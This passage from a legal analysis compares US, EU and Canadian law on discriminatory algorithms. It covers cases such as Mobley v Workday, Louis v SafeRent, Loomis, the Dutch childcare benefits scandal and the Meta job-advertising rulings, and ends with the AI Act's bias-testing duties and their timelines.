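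Workday also said that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs cannot check those tests, because a magistrate judge had ruled on 29 May that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, which its lawyers selected and whose results they used in their work (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A company can therefore run its audits through its lawyers and keep the results from the people it is accused of harming. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the plaintiffs can still calculate their own figures from applicants' records, but they must do so without the company's knowledge of its models.

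### One practice or thousands

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for their claims of discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. They quoted a Workday witness who said that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. Class certification is harder to win than the provisional order of 2025 and depends largely on whether the applicants are challenging the same practice.

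The plaintiffs argue that Workday's recommendation system is that practice. Lin had provisionally accepted this in 2025. She wrote that how the system works and whether it disadvantages older applicants are questions with the same answer for everyone it assessed. She thought the effect could vary between employers without defeating the claim, just as a national company's promotion policy can produce a disparity overall but none in some regions. If Workday argued that its customers' preferences caused any disparity, evidence about the system could settle that for everyone too.

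Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both. Workday says the plaintiffs are challenging three separate features. Candidate Skills Match compares résumés with job adverts, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built the features and trained them on different data, each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up, and recruiters then decide whom to reject. Workday concludes that a court would have to judge job by job whether it acted as an agent.

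The plaintiffs' own account of the bias helps Workday here. They allege that the software learns from each employer's existing staff and so favours applicants who resemble those employees. If so, it might disadvantage older applicants at a company with a young workforce but favour them at a company with an older one. Workday made this point about one tool in 2025. The plaintiffs would have an easier task if they limited a class to people who applied to employers that had switched on a single feature, one that scores applicants the same way for every customer.

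Workday also argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age collective. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025, Lin had suggested that the parties could use graduation dates to estimate age when identifying people to notify. Unless the plaintiffs have a similar estimate for their statistics, they cannot show the disparity that an age claim requires, even if Workday's system is a single practice.

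Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The 2024 figures amount to about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applications fail with or without AI. A few people's rejections could therefore look the same in both groups of employers even if the software treated older applicants worse. Detecting such a difference would require comparing older and younger applicants' results within each group.

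These are a defendant's arguments, and Lin has not ruled on them. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Settlements that changed a model

Workday has continued to contest the claims against it, but other companies have settled by agreeing to change or withdraw their software, as Meta did with the government over housing advertisements. A settlement usually includes no admission of liability and sets no precedent, but its terms show what the other side thought was wrong.

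*Louis v SafeRent* arose after the management company of a Massachusetts building rejected Mary Louis, a Black woman, as a tenant in 2021 because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm. The company told her that it did not accept appeals. Louis had paid her rent on time for 17 years, and a housing voucher would have covered much of the cost of the flat. She and another renter argued that the score counted credit history and unrelated debts but not vouchers. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower credit scores on average and were more likely to use vouchers, so the score harmed them disproportionately.

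SafeRent argued that it was not a landlord and made no decisions about housing, but in July 2023 the judge let the main housing claims proceed. The renters had alleged that SafeRent alone chose what went into the score and how much each item counted, and that landlords relied on the score without knowing how SafeRent had calculated it.

SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give landlords a score for applicants who use vouchers unless an independent body accepted by the plaintiffs has validated the score. Landlords can still see these applicants' background information but must weigh it themselves. The remedy fits the alleged fault well because it stops landlords from using a prediction that vouchers make less relevant. It doesn't correct any bias in the scores of Black and Hispanic renters without vouchers.

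Massachusetts's attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. According to the state, Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate of each college's former students, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. The feature resembles the college groupings that critics had attacked at Upstart. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained models on inconsistent decisions by its own staff, had failed to test them for disparate impact, and had automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card. Earnest agreed to test its models and set up a system for overseeing them, but did not admit wrongdoing.

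The last allegation against Earnest was about a written rule, not something a model had learned, and discrimination by such a rule is much easier to prove. *EEOC v iTutorGroup* was entirely about a written rule. The EEOC alleged that the company, which hired tutors to teach English online, had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims on behalf of more than 200 applicants. The alleged discrimination didn't require a model to learn anything, though news reports often call the case the first settlement over AI discrimination. Because someone had programmed the rule into the software, the EEOC could allege disparate treatment without comparing selection rates or discussing business necessity.

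The Federal Trade Commission did not rely on discrimination law in its action against Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of shops to alert staff to people it suspected of theft or other trouble. The system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period it issued more than 900 alerts for a single suspect, in more than 130 shops across the country. Staff followed customers, accused them in front of others, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

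The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the accuracy of its face-recognition system, used poor images and barely trained its staff. It also alleged that false matches were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. The Commission brought the case under consumer protection law as an *unfair practice*, which required a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The unequal error rates made the alleged injury worse, but the Commission did not have to prove a disparate impact claim. In December 2023 Rite Aid, which disputed the allegations, accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security and agreed to delete the images and any models built from them. These terms were harsher than those of any of the discrimination settlements, and the case relied on alleged careless use as much as on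 the model's errors.

### Cases that reached judgment

*State v Loomis*, the oldest of these cases, concerned whether a judge may use a risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and received six years in prison. The judge had referred to his high scores from COMPAS, the program whose error rates ProPublica later analysed. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the developer kept its method secret, so he could not check it. He also objected that the score described how groups of similar people behave rather than how he does, and that it took account of sex.

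In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's prison sentence, which the judge had imposed after seeing a computer-generated risk score. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. It accepted the use of sex in the calculation because men and women reoffend at different rates, so including sex made the scores more accurate. The US Supreme Court had rejected similar reasoning about women's pensions in *Los Angeles v Manhart*, but it decided that case under an employment statute, and Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

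The court in *Loomis* limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain the other reasons for a sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the score is based on group data, and that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population. They must also warn that the tool needs regular re-checking and that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. This last warning is weak because it gives a judge no idea how much to discount a particular score. *Loomis* shows that a court may tolerate a possible bias when a person makes the final decision, but the court did not test COMPAS for racial discrimination.

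*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v CoreLogic* went to trial on discrimination. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to speak or care for himself. In 2016 her building's manager refused after CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software reported a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a withdrawn shoplifting charge from before the accident. The plaintiffs argued that screening by criminal records disproportionately harms Black and Latino renters. In 2019 the judge let the claim proceed against CoreLogic even though it was not the landlord.

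After a trial, the same court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims in July 2023. It found that the manager had chosen which kinds of records would count and how far back to look, and that the manager, not CoreLogic, had decided what to do with the result. CoreLogic lost only on part of a credit-reporting claim, because it had obstructed Arroyo's request for her son's file. The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit. CrimSAFE sorted records into categories using settings the customer had selected, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat weights learned from data.

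In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and museums, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. In *American Council of Learned Societies v NEH*, scholarly societies argued that the government had punished people for the viewpoints and groups their work concerned. The court ruled for them in May 2026 and refused to let the government blame ChatGPT for the classifications, since officials had chosen the tool, written the question and acted on the answers.

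This ruling rested on the Constitution's protections of free speech and equal treatment. Those protections bind the government, not a private employer or landlord, and they require a discriminatory purpose or an explicit classification. The societies did not have to compare selection rates, and the government could not have won by proving business necessity. The case still bears on whether an employer is responsible for what a language model does with an applicant's name, because the court's reasoning supports the view that a user cannot pass responsibility to the software. But the officials had asked ChatGPT to look for what they wanted to penalise, whereas an employer who asks it to find the best candidate may not know that race affected the answer.

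### What decided the outcomes

Outcomes for vendors have depended largely on whose judgement the software applied. CoreLogic won because its customer had set the criteria. SafeRent settled after the judge provisionally accepted that its own weights decided who got a flat. Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet makes the same distinction in employment, which is why Workday stresses that its customers choose the settings and make the decisions. The distinction makes sense for a filter, but a learned score often reflects the judgement of both vendor and customer, because the vendor chooses the weights and the customer chooses the cut-off.

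Defendants have tended to settle when the other side could point to a specific design choice, such as setting an age limit, using a college's default rate or leaving out housing vouchers. None of those settlements required anyone to explain a bias spread across hundreds of small weights. Regulators did not penalize Goldman Sachs over complaints of sex bias in the Apple Card after regressions showed similar results for women and men with similar credit. The complainants had no design choice to cite in response.

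Claimants have survived motions to dismiss by citing a survey, public lending data or a long list of rejections. None of these would be enough at trial, where the claimant has to show how the model affected each group. Workday's lawyers say that the plaintiffs still lack such proof on age after more than three years, although Workday stores the applications on its platform.

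## European and Canadian law and rulings

Workday says the plaintiffs in *Mobley* lack statistics on age. European law gives claimants in that position more help than US law does, because a court can presume discrimination from partial evidence and require the defendant to disprove it.

### The European tests

European Union (EU) equality law consists mainly of directives, which each member state turns into its own statutes. The directives forbid race discrimination in work, education, welfare, housing and other services, and sex discrimination in work and most services. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, they cover only work, so an older borrower who suspects that a credit model is biased by age has to rely on national law.

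A claimant who alleges *direct discrimination*, meaning worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, does not have to prove that anyone wanted to discriminate. The EU directives allow few exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job, although employers can justify some unequal treatment based on age. Statistical accuracy generally does not justify direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums if sound statistics supported the difference. The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view of pensions in *Manhart*.

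A defendant is not liable for *indirect discrimination*, the European counterpart of disparate impact, if it can justify the practice. The practice must have a legitimate aim, be appropriate (it serves that aim) and be necessary (nothing less harmful would serve the aim well enough). The call centre in the earlier example would meet the first two requirements, since it wants staff who stay and its model predicts who will. But it would also have to show why it could not use the version without the commute feature, and losing one percentage point of accuracy might not be a sufficient reason.

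*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* criticises this test as open-ended. Whether a justification succeeds depends on all the circumstances, so a company often cannot tell in advance whether its model is lawful.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Under the directives, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume direct or indirect discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. The Court of Justice developed this rule for employers whose decisions nobody could understand. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements without explaining them, and men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average across a fairly large number of workers, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

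An individual applicant rarely has such averages. In *Meister* (2012), an engineer born in Russia was twice rejected for the same job without an interview. The Court held that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that a judge could consider the company's refusal to tell her anything as one factor in establishing a presumption of discrimination.

Britain kept the same tests after leaving the EU. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion exam at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they had to show the gap but did not have to explain it. That should help claimants challenging the use of a model whose weights nobody can interpret.

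An institution can rebut a presumption of discrimination. Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, had to shine a lamp on her face before her university's exam software would detect it. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, found that her experience, together with research on face detection and dark skin, justified a presumption of discrimination. In 2023 it accepted the university's log data, which indicated that the software had worked no worse for her than for others. It faulted the university only for handling her complaint carelessly.

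### Whether a proxy can discriminate directly

In *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Deman takes the usual view that the concept of direct discrimination is of limited use for AI systems, because most of them rely on proxies. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth had disputed this view in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), arguing that some biased models discriminate directly. If they are right, companies that use those models cannot defend them as accurate or useful.

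Part of their argument concerns features that correspond exactly to a protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, at 61, had to pay, while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners. The EU Court of Justice went further in *Dekker* (1990). It held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason, even though most women are not pregnant. On this reasoning, Amazon's models discriminated directly when they marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

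The rest of the argument is about the reasons for a decision. British courts accept that a manager can discriminate directly through unconscious prejudice. Adams-Prassl and colleagues see no good reason to treat the discrimination as indirect when a model learns that prejudice from the manager's past decisions and repeats it.

Few proxies match a protected group exactly. In the lending example, a tenth of the applicants in zone 1 belong to the favoured group and lose their loans too. A combination of a hundred weak features might identify group membership almost perfectly, but a court would still have to decide how close the match must be. The Court of Justice has been willing to accept an inexact match when the reason for using the proxy is ethnic. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere.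 The Court held that this was direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain. But that ruling depends on why someone acted, and there may be no such reason behind a bias that a system has learned.

*CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015) is a further obstacle to the argument from past prejudice. The English Court of Appeal held that a manager who innocently relies on a colleague's prejudiced report does not discriminate directly, and a recruiter who relies on a model's score is in much the same position. A claimant could sue over the colleague's report as a separate act, but the managers whose old decisions trained the model never assessed the new applicant.

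Adams-Prassl and colleagues' argument for direct discrimination is most convincing when a single feature reveals the protected trait, such as the word "women's" on a résumé, and probably also when a language model changes its answer because of a name. The argument is weaker when bias is spread over many small weights. Courts will most likely keep treating that kind of bias as indirect discrimination.

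The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters less in Canada. In *Meiorin* (1999), a forest firefighter in British Columbia lost her job for failing a new running test that about 35% of women and 65 to 70% of men passed at the first attempt. The Supreme Court of Canada replaced the separate tests for direct and indirect discrimination with a single legal test. Once the claimant shows that a standard harms people because of a protected characteristic, the employer must prove that it adopted the standard in good faith for a purpose connected to the job, and that it could not accommodate those people without undue hardship.

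### Formulas that somebody wrote

Two of the earliest European rulings on automated scoring concerned written formulas. In 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a Finnish man credit to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked into his income. It had scored him on statistics about people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, so he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

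In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal held that this was direct discrimination. It prohibited the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable only if the company continued. The country's equality ombudsman had obtained the points table, which was almost enough to prove the case. Discrimination would have been much harder to prove if a learned model had produced the same effect without such a table.

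The court in Bologna dealt with a formula that ignored a relevant difference. Deliveroo ranked its Italian riders by how reliably they turned up for sessions they had booked and how often they worked at peak times. The top-ranked riders could choose their sessions from 11 a.m. on Mondays, while others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m., when fewer were left. Riders who cancelled less than 24 hours ahead could lose ranking whatever their reason, including illness or a strike.

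Three trade unions sued Deliveroo, and on 31 December 2020 an Italian court found indirect discrimination. Riders who joined a strike risked getting worse shifts, and the court treated this as discrimination based on personal belief, which in Italian law includes trade union activity. Because the burden of proof had shifted to Deliveroo, its failure to show how its algorithm actually worked counted against it. The court also noted that the system made allowances for accidents during a shift and for technical faults, so Deliveroo could have chosen to allow for other reasons. It ordered the company, which had already dropped the system, to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling.

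### Job advertisements on Facebook

The Dutch ruling on Meta dealt with a bias that the software had learned. The campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook in the Netherlands and five other countries, as American researchers had done. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher. It adds that the software learns from what users click on.

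On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that the Institute treated the advertisements as a service covered by Dutch equality law. Global Witness's tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its software for stereotyping and to counteract it, and that Meta had not shown it did so.

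Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that Meta had acknowledged its algorithm can use a user's recorded gender. That might have supported a finding of direct discrimination, but the complainants had asked about indirect discrimination. The ruling is not legally binding, but a court hearing the same dispute would have to consider it.

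France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Kumararajah reports in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that, in the French case, about nine in ten viewers of the mechanic advertisement were men, nine in ten viewers of the preschool one were women, and seven in ten viewers of one for pilots were men. The watchdog recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report on them. According to LexisNexis, Meta said that it disagreed and was assessing its options. Neither body could impose enforceable targets like those Meta had accepted for housing advertisements in the United States.

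*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) describes a dating app, Breeze, whose operators suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users. In 2023 the Dutch institute agreed that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination. In the United States, a company in Breeze's position would have to worry that correcting the algorithm was unlawful under *Ricci*.

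### Public bodies that never checked

Courts in Britain and Canada have ruled against public bodies for failing to check whether their tools were biased, without finding that the tools were biased. South Wales Police used live face recognition to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whom the cameras had probably scanned twice in Cardiff, challenged the practice. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for him because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, the force's data protection assessment was flawed, and the force had breached the public sector equality duty.

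That duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had never tried to check whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. The vendor would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that a public authority cannot delegate its duty to a vendor. Having an officer check each match before acting was not enough to meet the duty.

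The court declared the force's use of the system unlawful but did not ban the technology. The ruling led to a test of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, which reported in 2023 that errors did not differ significantly between groups at the recommended setting. At looser settings, the software produced more false matches for Black people.

*Ewert v Canada* (2018) concerned older statistical tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tests that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The scores can affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole. Nobody had shown that the tests worked for Indigenous prisoners, and the service had known of concerns about cultural bias since 2000.

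In Ewert v. Canada (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven votes to two that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken its governing statute, which requires it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about prisoners is accurate. The service should at least have investigated whether the tests it used to assess risk were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Without that research, Ewert could not prove that the tests overstated the risk these prisoners posed, so his constitutional claims, including one for discrimination, failed. The court issued a declaration but did not order the service to stop using the tests.

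Both rulings depend on duties that bind public authorities, and a private employer that bought the same software would not have breached either.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning system to select childcare benefit applications for checks. Deman writes that it used nationality as a risk factor and gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. Officials reviewed high-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave no reasons for the scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. Some parents fell into poverty, and some lost custody of their children.

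The parents could not see the scores, so the bias stayed hidden for years even though nationality was an explicit input. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament gradually uncovered the wider affair, and the Dutch data protection authority published its findings on nationality in July 2020, seven years after the system came into use. The government resigned in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, because fraud teams also targeted groups of parents without using the model, and officials demanded the whole benefit back over small mistakes.

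The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021. It found that the administration had kept records of about 1.4 million people's dual nationality without needing them, and that its use of nationality in the risk model and in fraud investigations was unlawful and discriminatory. In April 2022 it fined the administration another €3.7 million for a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines were for misusing personal data, so the authority did not have to compare groups' selection rates or assess a justification. This was quicker than a discrimination claim, but the approach works best when a system uses an explicit feature like nationality.

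A later Dutch case involved proxies for ethnic origin. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to select students for checks on whether they really lived away from their parents. The profile scored students on type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. It did not use ethnic origin, but it selected students with a migration background disproportionately often, and again years passed before anyone compared the results by origin. The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination in 2024, and the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

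### What a rejected person can find out

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which would not properly explain the assessment.

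The Court held that the company must describe, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result, for example that they would have passed with one fewer recent change of address. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law could not exclude the right whenever a business secret was at stake.

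The right to an explanation covers only decisions made solely by automated means, but *SCHUFA* (2023) extended it to many vendors. In that case, about a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The agency therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by saying that the lender made the decision. In the United States, SafeRent and Workday made a similar argument about their customers.

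These judgments let a claimant learn which facts lowered their own score, and perhaps that one of them was a likely proxy. They do not give the claimant other people's results, so the claimant cannot tell from them whether a model disadvantages women or an ethnic minority. A union or campaign group could collect many people's explanations, but it would first have to find those people.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the text, under which the explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, but AlgoSoc expects the GDPR to overshadow it and its practical effect to be limited. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article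 86* says the right starts on 2 August 2026, and the amendment of July 2026 did not expressly change that date. But the rules that define a high-risk system now apply only from December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

### The AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI somewhat as product safety law regulates machines. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, targeted job advertisements, credit scoring, public benefits, education and parts of policing. Deman argues that the Act is suited to reducing bias as a technical fault, and that whether the result is unlawful is still a question for discrimination law.

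Article 10, whose amended wording appears in the European Commission's *Article 10*, places the main duties on bias on vendors. They must examine their training and test data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. They must pay special attention to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when police use arrest forecasts to decide where to patrol. They must also state what the data are supposed to measure, such as cost or illness, and use data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The Act does not specify how large a disparity is acceptable or which measure of bias to use.

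The GDPR restricts the use of *special categories* of data, which include data on race, health, religion and sexual orientation. The original AI Act let only vendors of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to vendors of other AI systems and models. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

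Companies may use the data only if

- it is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work,
- they restrict access, protect the data and record why they needed it,
- no other party receives or sees the data, and
- they delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

Read literally, the third condition would stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, and the fourth makes it harder to check later whether a correction lasted. Later checks matter because bias can change, as it did in Amsterdam's Smart Check, where the bias reversed during the pilot. The permission also doesn't help when nobody has collected the data.

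Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses that the new permission creates no duty to look for bias. EDF (2026), a federation of disability organisations, had objected to the proposal because it made sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities wanted the permission kept narrow. Both concerns are reasonable, but some permission is needed because a company that is not allowed to record ethnicity cannot measure ethnic bias reliably.

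The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 10, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one copy of a hiring system by 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same system without meeting the new requirements. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, but the exemption gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged. It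 is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change.

### Compared with the United States

| | US employment law | EU law | Canadian human rights law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment of an individual | Claimant must prove intent | After a presumption, defendant must disprove discrimination | Claimant need not prove intent |
| Neutral practice | Claimant proves a disparity and its cause; employer proves business necessity | After a presumption, defendant proves the practice is appropriate and necessary | Defendant must justify the practice |
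| Less harmful alternative | Claimant must show one | Defendant must show that none would do | Defendant must show undue hardship |

The largest difference for machine learning is in the last row, because a European defendant that never searched for a fairer model will find it hard to prove that the one it used was necessary. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds employers responsible when their recruitment software discriminates, which leaves fewer grounds for the American dispute over whether the vendor or the employer made the decision.

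US discrimination law does not treat a failure to test for bias as a breach in itself, though the Federal Trade Commission counted it against Rite Aid under consumer law, and California lets courts consider it. In Europe and Canada, some public bodies must already check for bias, and the Dutch ruling on Meta suggests that large platforms may have to as well. Hiring vendors in the EU have been allowed to use ethnic data to look for bias since July 2026, but the AI Act does not require them to look for it until December 2027.
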